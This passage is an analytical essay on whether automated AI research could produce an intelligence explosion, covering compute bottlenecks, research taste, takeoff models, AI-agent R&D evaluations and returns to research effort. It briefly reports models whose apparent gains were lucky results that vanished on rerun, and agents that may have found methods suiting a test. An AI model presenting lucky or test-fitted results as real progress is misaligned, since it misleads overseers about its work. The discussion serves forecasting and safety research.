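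That last argument is weaker than it looks. A commenter on Davidson's post notes that when a company's budget per model rises from $1 million to $100 million, it can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's size for half the model's cost. The number of such experiments within each company need not have fallen, even if the world could afford fewer. Davidson believes the number per company did fall but isn't confident. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that OpenAI wasn't short of experiments. The $4.5 billion it spent outside final runs would have paid for about 900 experiments that each cost 1% as much as the year's final runs combined, although some of that money went to other things.

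Whether small experiments are good enough also depends on how many innovations show their value only in large runs.

Better experimental design can also stretch a fixed compute budget. With abundant labour, a company could think much harder about each experiment, stop failing runs early and optimize every piece of code. A washing-machine factory would gain far less from extra thought. After discussing the possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum pace is below ten times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

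These are judgements about a situation nobody has observed, and he admits that a sceptic can accept a low maximum. Part of the benefit would also have to come from skill in choosing experiments, which AI systems may not have.

Finally, Davidson argues that there are several routes to better AI, and an explosion needs only one that doesn't require much compute. Better scaffolding around existing models, or a loop in which models produce training data for their successors, might be enough. Such a route could plausibly work for a while, but it may run out early and produce a growth spurt rather than an explosion. The data loop also needs compute, because testing a new dataset means training a model on it.

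### Greenblatt's objection to the formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that the formula fits AI research if ρ is well below zero. In a comment on Davidson's post, he estimates that since 2012 the compute available for experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become the limit long ago, and companies would have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper, but they have spent a growing share.

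He also imagines a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and are at best as good as OpenAI's median employee. This company would probably progress about ten times more slowly. It would be a strange coincidence if labour mattered that much up to exactly the level of today's researchers and hardly at all beyond it.

Davidson accepts the historical objection to the simple formula, but he notes that labour and compute could still be complements if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. That number hasn't grown by powers of ten, because frontier models have grown along with compute budgets. Companies would then have had to keep spending more on compute merely to avoid a bottleneck. The example of the slow-thinking staff is harder to reconcile with this version of the formula. The formula implies that their company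 would have little use for more compute, although in reality it could at least run every experiment at a larger scale. Davidson considers this the best argument against the near-frontier version, but not a decisive one.

He thinks compute probably wouldn't block an explosion early on but could well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. In his view, the difference between ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 is minor until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, when labour has grown only a thousandfold, the pace with ρ = −0.2 is already a third of the pace with ρ = 0.

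### Four laboratories and two opposite results

Growing compute budgets don't prove that compute and labour are substitutes, because prices changed as well. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how substitutable the two are from the way companies responded to those prices. They had 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

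They estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1−ρ). Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose wages stay the same and compute becomes ten times cheaper. If σ is 0.5, companies use about three times as much compute per employee, and their compute bill per employee falls by about two thirds. If σ is 2, they use a hundred times as much and the bill rises tenfold.

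Whitfill and Wu find a σ of 2.58 when they use raw compute as the input. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. On this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and extra AI researchers could make a lot of progress with a fixed number of chips.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the frontier, which is experiment compute divided by the training compute of the company's models. The equation gains a term for training compute, T:

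ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1−σ) × ln T + constant.

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

The results differ because the price of compute fell by one measure and rose by the other. A single arithmetic operation became much cheaper, but frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment at 1% of their size became more expensive. Compute's share of the budget grew, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes if compute was getting cheaper, but complements if it was getting more expensive.

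The dispute is over whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier model. If an experiment of 10²⁰ FLOP is as informative when the best model takes 10²⁷ FLOP as it was when the best model took 10²⁴, the right input is raw compute. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the frontier run, the right input is research compute relative to the compute of that run. Better software then doesn't relieve the shortage, because it makes the experiment and the frontier model more powerful by the same factor. A company could avoid this by holding its frontier model at a fixed capability and using all the compute this saves for experiments. That might work for long enough to make its AI researchers much cheaper to run, but not if the company also wants to keep making them more capable.

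Whitfill and Wu offer one statistical reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change σ, but it changes σ drastically. They do, however, consider the data behind the raw-compute version better.

The data are a serious problem, especially for the near-frontier version. Companies don't publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The estimate therefore depends only on how the number of employees changed with prices and training compute, and doesn't reflect whether companies ran more or fewer large experiments.

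The true ratio was probably very different. Epoch AI's breakdown implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs in 2024. An error of the same size every year would not matter, but the ratio can change quickly. In 2025, just after the study's data end, OpenAI could run more experiments near the frontier than before, because GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 while OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose by 80%.

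Many of the wages are also guesses based on job advertisements and salary websites. With so few companies and so much guesswork, both estimates of σ are weak evidence. They are useful for showing which fact about experiments matters most.

### How much compute matters today

At today's mix of inputs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to experiment compute (1−a in the formula) is easier to estimate than ρ. There are two rough ways to estimate it.

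The simplest way to estimate how much progress depends on compute and on staff is to look at budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses its inputs well, the elasticity for each equals its share of spending. At the best mix, the last dollar spent on compute brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. If compute takes two thirds of the budget and staff the rest, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it must bring twice as much progress.

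Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this reasoning to OpenAI. In 2024 it reportedly spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. The share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include the stock those staff receive, and count a wider range of research compute. They use the midpoint, 67%. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, R&D compute made up a similar share of combined spending on R&D compute and staff at two other companies, 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai.

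Budgets may be a poor guide to how much labour and compute matter in such a fast-growing industry. Good researchers are scarce at any price, and Anthropic buys its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so this year's spending partly reflects last year's expectations. Another commenter on Davidson's post suspects that AI companies spend too little on labour for historical and cultural reasons, which would mean that compute's share of the budget overstates its importance. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even then the shares show what the companies themselves believe.

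Greenblatt instead estimates how much researchers would slow down with less compute. Based on his own guesses and some poll questions, he thinks that cutting their compute to a tenth would slow them by a factor of about 2.5 once they had adapted, which implies an elasticity of log₁₀ 2.5, or about 0.4. If the elasticity were 0.67, the same cut would slow them by a factor of 4.7.

Using 0.4 rather than 0.67 greatly increases the estimated effect of extra labour. At ρ = 0, a thousand times the labour would speed up progress about 60-fold with Greenblatt's 0.4 but only tenfold with the budget share of 0.67. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 98 times today's pace with an elasticity of 0.4 and about 7 times with 0.67. The ceiling of 32 in the table assumes Davidson's elasticity of 0.5. He chose it because companies evidently want both more researchers and more chips, but they would also want both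 at 0.4 or 0.67.

### Experiments that could settle it

A laboratory could measure the elasticity directly by randomly assigning different compute budgets to similar research teams and comparing the efficiency gains they find. A team with a tenth of the usual compute should make about 40% as much progress if Greenblatt is right, or about 21% if the estimate based on the budget share is right. The teams would have to work separately, because otherwise those with less compute could use the discoveries of those with more.

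Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying researchers' labour as well as compute, but acknowledge that this would be expensive. A company could reduce the expense by using AI systems in place of people. It could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would help us estimate the elasticity. Near ρ = 0, a manager who agrees with Greenblatt should say that doubling the researchers would speed up progress by about 50% and doubling the compute by about 30%, whereas an elasticity of 0.67 implies about 25% for researchers and 60% for compute. But we would learn almost nothing about ρ from the answers. With a = 0.5, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41% if there is no ceiling and by 37% if the ceiling is 4, a difference too small for any manager to judge.

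AI labour is more promising because a company can increase it a thousandfold without hiring anyone. Suppose it gave one AI researcher a fixed budget for experiments, then gave a thousand of them the same total budget. With a = 0.5, the pace of progress should rise about 32-fold if ρ is 0 and less than fourfold if ρ is −0.5. The result would be evidence about full automation only if the AI researchers were good enough, and the company would have to count the compute that runs them separately from the compute they use for experiments.

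Even a clear answer might hold only for models of the size tested. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, the company would need to repeat the test, asking the researchers to improve larger and larger models with the same experiment budget. Raw compute would be the better measure if their discoveries helped the large models as much as the small ones. If the gains shrank as the models grew, experiments near the frontier would be the scarce input.

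## Judgement in choosing experiments

When experiments are scarce, a research team gains by choosing them well. Research taste is skill in judging which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. A company whose AI systems had better taste than its people could make faster progress with the chips it already owns, so a shortage of compute for experiments would matter less. So far, AI systems seem very good at running experiments and trying variations, but weaker at deciding which ideas deserve a serious test and when to give up on them.

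### What taste is and isn't

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats taste as the ability to set research directions, select experiments and learn from them. This is a different skill from having ideas, since someone can propose a hundred changes to a training recipe without knowing which ones to test. Writing code quickly gets a chosen experiment running sooner, and more compute lets a team run more experiments, but neither improves the choice of experiments. General intelligence helps, but a brilliant physicist new to AI would have little sense of which small-scale results hold up in large runs, because people learn much of that from seeing such results.

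The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Two of its most prolific contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One tinkered for about 20 hours before finding a promising signal for a single record. Once an idea worked, writing it up as a finished entry was usually quick, and in one case took ten minutes. Faster coding would have saved them some time, but knowing in advance which ideas would fail would have saved far more.

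### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a team has 1,000 ideas and enough compute to test 100 of them. It forecasts the value of each idea and tests the best tenth by its own forecast. Let c be the correlation between the forecasts and the true values, which is 0 if the forecasts are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. If both follow a normal distribution, ideas with forecasts z standard deviations above average have true values that average c × z standard deviations above average. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, so the average value of the ideas the team tests is

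1.76 × c standard deviations above that of all its ideas.

With c = 0.2 this is 0.35, and with c = 0.4 it is 0.70, so doubling the correlation doubles the yield. If the team instead keeps c at 0.2 and produces ten times as many ideas of the same quality, but still tests 100, it will be testing the top hundredth. These average 2.67 standard deviations, so the yield rises by about half, to 0.53. Even a hundred times as many ideas wouldn't quite double the original 0.35. AI systems can produce ideas at almost no cost, but a longer list brings only a modest gain if the team has no better way of choosing from it, and no gain if c = 0.

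The value of research ideas probably isn't normally distributed, because most ideas do little and a few, like the Transformer, are very valuable. Suppose the logarithm of an idea's value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The best 1% of ideas then account for 37% of the total value. Here c is the correlation between the forecast and the logarithm of the idea's value.

| Choice of tests | Normal values: standard deviations above average | Skewed values: multiple of the average idea |
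|---|---|---|
| Best tenth, c = 0.4 | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| Best tenth, c = 0.8 | 1.40 | 6.2 |
| Best hundredth of ten times as many ideas, c = 0.4 | 1.07 | 6.3 |

When the values of ideas are skewed, having ten times as many ideas can help as much as doubling the correlation. A longer list contains more of the rare, very valuable ideas, and fairly good forecasts lead the team to test some of them. When forecasts are poorer, improving judgement again helps more. Starting from c = 0.2, doubling the correlation increases the yield by 67%, while having ten times as many ideas increases it by 43%.

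The calculation also assumes that very valuable ideas tend to look promising beforehand. If breakthroughs look like any other idea until someone tests them, the number a team finds depends only on how many tests it runs. Experiment compute would then matter much more than taste.

Taste is also hard to measure because successes are rare. If two researchers each test 20 ideas a year, and 1% of the first's ideas and 2% of the second's turn out to be important, the first will have no important success in 82% of years and the second will have none in 67%. It is therefore hard to tell from one year's results which of them has better taste.

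### Taste as a multiplier on progress

The AI Futures model makes taste the main source of a possible explosion. It calculates research effort as

research effort = taste × experiment throughput.

Experiment throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute, using the same kind of formula as Davidson's with a ρ of about −0.16, so extra coders run into a compute bottleneck. Taste avoids this bottleneck because it multiplies the result. A team with a taste of 2 learns as much from each experiment as an ordinary team learns from two.

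The model assigns a taste of 1 to the median human researcher and 3.7 to the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, so each standard deviation between them multiplies taste by about 1.53. Each doubling of effective compute raises AI taste by a fixed number of these standard deviations. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average taste of the AI systems and the remaining humans. This average improves slowly while AI systems replace only the weakest researchers, then faster once the whole company relies on AI judgement.

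The model's forecasts of an explosion start from an "Automated Coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The next milestone is an AI system whose taste matches that of the best human researcher, when people are no longer needed for software research. The outcome then depends on whether taste can improve fast enough to speed up progress without more compute or better coding. The model's term for such a speed-up is a "taste-only singularity".

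Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If coding and compute are fixed, the increase has to come from better taste. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency raises AI taste by a factor of more than 1.5, which is just under one human standard deviation. If the researcher at the 99.9th percentile were only twice as good as the median, one standard deviation would be a factor of 1.25, and AI systems would have to gain 1.8 standard deviations per doubling. Whether the model predicts an explosion can therefore depend on how much better than the median the best researchers are assumed to be.

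The evidence for such judgements is slight. A survey with 12 responses supports the assumption that each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about the same factor. The estimates behind experiment throughput are also opinions, for example about how people would perform with ten times the compute or with unlimited coding labour. The 90% interval for the pace of progress with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201.

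The forecasts are therefore uncertain too. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gives a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity and a median time of about five years from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. The result is especially sensitive to how fast AI taste improves with effective compute. A less favourable value for any one of several other inputs, including the 3.7 and how much losing experiment compute slows progress, can raise the median time to more than six and a half years.

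Lifland's own median is about two years and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's is about a year and a half, both shorter than the model's. Lifland's is shorter mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the rest of the economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo considers the model the best of its kind, but he trusts its estimate of the speed of an explosion less than its estimate of when AI will automate coding.

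The model's largest extrapolation is to taste beyond the human range. By its rule, an AI system nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have a taste of about 50, but nobody knows whether ideas 50 times as good exist. The model does eventually limit taste, but that limit is also a guess. The model also averages taste across researchers, which is crude because a few people with excellent taste can set the direction for everyone else in a real laboratory.

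### Can taste improve itself?

Supporters of the idea that improvements in taste could speed up further improvements call the result the "Tastularity". They argue that the very best researchers may have ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, despite having almost the same brain size, genes and amount of experience. If such small differences produce such a large gap in taste, human taste is probably far below the limit, and minds that differ more widely from ours in size or experience could have much better taste. An AI system with the taste of a top researcher might then double its taste, and double it again in less time.

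The tenfold figure is a guess, and the AI Futures model implies only a little over a twofold difference between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles. Reputations may also exaggerate the differences, because when important successes are rare, some of the researchers with the best records will have been lucky. But the argument depends only on better-than-human taste being possible, and it would be surprising if the best living researchers had reached the maximum. It is harder to find a method for producing better taste quickly than to show that it could exist.

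One such method would be to train AI systems to predict the results of experiments. An AI system could practise on tens of thousands of experiments and check each forecast against the result, which no person could do. It could then skip experiments with predictable results and run the most informative ones. A sympathetic reply to the Tastularity argument includes a guess that, with gains of this sort, doubling software efficiency would be equivalent to multiplying AI research labour by about 2.5, instead of by 2.

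Oliver Sourbut, who has written about the automation of research, doubts that taste can grow independently of compute. In his view, researchers build it up by seeing experiments, either directly or through papers and colleagues. It also goes out of date, because people forget and because a feel for last year's models applies less well to this year's. A simple version of his account is

yearly change in taste = e × X − d × T,

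where X is the number of experiments per year, e is how much taste each one adds, T is the current stock of taste and d is the fraction that goes out of date each year. Taste stops growing when T = eX/d. Under these assumptions, a company that stops running more experiments will find that its taste levels off, however many AI researchers it has. Longer thought before each experiment helps, but Sourbut expects its benefit to diminish steeply.

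In the same equation, a better learner can get round the limit by gaining more taste from each experiment, which raises e without extra chips. Sourbut accepts this, and describes the efficiency of learning from experiments as the main influence on research progress besides the number of experiments. AI systems may have a large advantage here because copies can share what they learn. If a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance, a human expert might follow ten of them closely, whereas an AI system could learn from all 1,000. Sourbut replies that people in the same laboratory also share a good deal, so the advantage is smaller than it looks.

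Pooling experience would probably improve AI systems' judgement a lot, but only once. After a system has learned from every experiment, it needs more experiments or a better way of learning to improve further. For judgement to keep improving itself with fixed compute, AI systems have to keep finding better ways to learn, faster than progress makes their old experience obsolete.

Researchers could measure how quickly taste goes out of date by asking a model whose training data end on a known date to predict the results of experiments from one month, six months and a year later. A steep fall in accuracy would support Sourbut's view. If accuracy hardly fell, AI systems could acquire taste from existing records and use it for a long time.

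### Comparing single decisions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) reports a test of individual research decisions. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

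Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Opus 4.6 won 55%, Opus 4.7 won 59%, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the gaps between neighbouring models could be noise, but the overall rise probably isn't.

Each model made one suggestion and could not test it first, so more attempts cannot explain the improvement. This is therefore one of the few results about judgement alone. However, Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At a further 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

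The two sets allow a rough estimate of how Mythos Preview compares with the researchers overall. If every research decision belonged to one set or the other, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest, more than two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be detours for it to beat them overall. That seems unlikely for skilled people.

A Claude model also acted as judge, and might share the preferences of the models it was judging. The low score on the second set suggests that it doesn't always favour their suggestions. Still, it compared a real step, whose consequences it could see, with a suggestion that nobody had carried out. A better test would pick decisions at random, carry out both the real and the suggested next steps, and compare the results.

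### Whole projects judged by experts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents' judgement over a whole project. They gave the agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when tables of data have changed too much for a model to handle reliably. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

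Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credits for chips, and web access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

The agents tested their first hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. Neither coding nor a lack of ideas explains the failure, since they ran hundreds of experiments, fixed all but one of the technical faults they met, and began with hypotheses similar to those of the original researchers. The agent on the persona question had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed,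 and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

Both agents could also have made more attempts. They could see how much money and time they had left, yet they spent less than half of their model budgets. They used more compute to confirm a weak finding instead of returning to a better question. This is good evidence that the result reflects poor judgement rather than a shortage of attempts.

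The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the flaws that the human graders later found most serious. But it listed them alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If models are better at recognizing poor research than at avoiding it, developers could use the reviews as a training signal. Kirgis and colleagues point out, though, that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

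Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so neither Claude nor the original software was the sole cause. Before the experiment, twelve of the coauthors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak accept or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

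Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the study with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models earned clear acceptances, the weakness in judgement would look temporary. The researchers also concede that nobody knows how much of the work at a leading AI company resembles these open-ended questions.

Anthropic argues that most algorithmic progress doesn't depend on ideas as important as the Transformer, which arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, AI systems could speed up progress a great deal even if people still chose the direction. But those people could then limit progress, and Cunningham and colleagues list "lack of taste" among the reasons human labour might remain a bottleneck.

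### Searching against a fixed score

AI systems do best when they can check each attempt against a score. At every model release, Anthropic asks its new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and the measure are fixed, and a failed attempt takes little time or compute. Under these conditions, a researcher can test many ideas and keep the ones that work, so forecasts matter much less than in the example of the 1,000 ideas.

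Another Anthropic project, on how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, gave the agents more freedom. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of this gap in about a week. Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

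The agents clearly did useful research, but the comparison doesn't distinguish better choices of experiment from more attempts. Two people working 40 hours each would have put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents may partly have found methods that suited the test.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader experiment, in which AI agents were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattery of the user and giving in to prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured the effect. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one,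 compared with 20% for experienced human researchers.

This result transferred better. The best methods also worked on benchmarks not used in the search, in simulated conversations, and on models more than four times as large, so the agents had done more than exploit a few tests. But they reached 85% by repeatedly testing and revising their methods, so the figure reflects both the quality of their choices and the number of their attempts. Comparing the agents' first proposals with the researchers' first proposals would be a better test of taste.

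### Low-hanging apples

If an agent can do a week of a researcher's work for less than the researcher's wage, it might seem that a company could run it a hundred times and get a hundred weeks of research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may fail. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low branches, while a person is slower and can reach them all. In their equation,

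share of apples remaining = λ e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) e^(−hH),

λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples.

Suppose 30% of the apples are within the agent's reach (λ = 0.3), and it finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does (a = 1, h = 0.1). With three units of money, the agent picks 28.5% of the apples and a person picks 26%. With three more units each, the agent picks only another 1.4% of the apples, while the person picks another 19%. In this example, the company should switch from agents to people after spending 1.35 units.

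Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of agents to bring a jump in progress and then a return to the human pace, rather than a lasting acceleration. They put the contribution of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another, so the estimate is rough.

An agent set up by Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, which together cut the time to match GPT-2 by about 11%. These were real improvements that Karpathy had missed, but they were mostly adjustments to existing settings. Muon, an optimizer that people developed for the NanoGPT contest, cut training time by 21% by itself and has since been used to train much larger models.

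METR used the NanoGPT speedrun to measure agents' expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person's progress catches up with an agent's. Speedrun contestants try to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, and between May 2024 and April 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR drew on interviews and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500.

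METR then started six models from the record of March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, so the models had only selected lucky results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made real improvements of about 1.5% and about 1%, which give them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300, respectively.

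These horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The size of the improvement is more certain. A 1.5% improvement for up to $10,000 is small compared with the 57% cut in training time that contestants had made since January 2025.

The agents made plenty of attempts but seem to have lacked good ideas about what to try. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas that METR submitted for review, but he described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He admired some of them, including a faster way of loading training data that GPT-5.5 found by examining its own logs.

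Spending on experiments gives a more direct comparison of judgement. The two contributors METR interviewed each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and six of those records alone brought a combined improvement of 9.8%. The agents spent 70–90% of their budgets on experiments and achieved 1.5% at most. People apparently learned far more from each dollar of compute. METR may have caused some of the difference by giving each agent constant access to 32 chips, which it thinks encouraged waste. The agents also started from a later record, although METR found that the human cost of a 1% improvement had hardly changed over the previous year.

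The apple-picking model doesn't fit these results perfectly. It predicts that an agent soon reaches a ceiling. The two oldest AI models did, but the newest ones kept finding small improvements as their spending grew into the thousands of dollars. Progress could also continue in two ways that the apple-picking model leaves out. A human discovery can put new improvements within the agents' reach, and agents can help people search instead of working alone.

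The model also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. If the improvements found by one generation of AI systems give the next generation good enough judgement to find even more, the process can sustain itself without people. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current systems' ability, and on whether finding the easy ones leads to better judgement at all. Thousands of small adjustments might make AI systems cheaper to run without improving their judgement.

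A company could test that second condition by giving successive models the same research problem and allowing each only 20 experiments. A model couldn't then succeed by trying hundreds of variants, so any improvement between generations would have to come from choosing better experiments or making better use of the results. The company could compare the models with human researchers given the same allowance. Because important successes are rare, it would need to repeat the test on many problems to distinguish good judgement from luck.

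## Returns to research effort and the condition for an explosion

An improvement in AI software makes AI researchers more productive, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. An explosion requires the first effect to be stronger than the second, which is premise 4 of the feedback argument. Economists compare the two effects with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. In the simplest version of the argument, progress speeds up by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

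### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying model in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β.

Here A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate. At a lower λ, doubling effort raises the growth rate by less, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

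When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left side of the equation is constant, so I^λ and A^β must grow equally fast. The growth rate of I^λ is λ times that of I, and the growth rate of A^β is β times that of A. Therefore

λ × growth of I = β × growth of A,

and

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of I.

If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2, because efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort. Estimating r this way requires only two growth rates, so it is much easier than estimating λ or β. But the method is exact only if progress is steady.

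### When software supplies the researchers

In the past, research effort grew because companies and universities hired people and bought chips. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so I grows in proportion to A. Replacing I with A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β).

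If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency improves, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, each doubling takes a third longer than the last if r is 0.71, and a quarter less time if r is 1.71. These are the fizzling and accelerating cases in the first table of doubling times.

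The threshold of 1 applies only if software is the only thing improving. Erdil and colleagues also model an economy in which rising output pays for more capital, which contributes to research. In that model, growth becomes infinite in finite time if r + α is above 1, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. With α = 0.3, an r just over 0.7 would be enough. An AI company that uses its growing revenue to buy chips is in a similar position, so an r slightly below 1 rules out an explosion from software alone but not one that also draws on new hardware.

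### Chess programs, image recognition and other software

The best data in *Estimating Idea Production* come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests its developers run each day, and they convert the program's gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, but when they fit the model to the whole series, they get 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

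Estimating r by dividing progress by growth in effort can be badly wrong when progress isn't steady. A team of constant size can improve a new program for years, and dividing its progress by zero growth in effort would make r infinite. Stockfish's progress was also uneven, and jumped sharply in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fitted value is more credible, but its margin of error is too wide to show that r is below 1.

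For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues knew only the average rate of improvement. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
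| Solvers for logical formulas, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but each depends on a single growth rate, which is not enough to test whether the Jones model describes the field. The highest value is especially rough because its two-year doubling time comes from combining a study's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for chips. The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much compute it uses.

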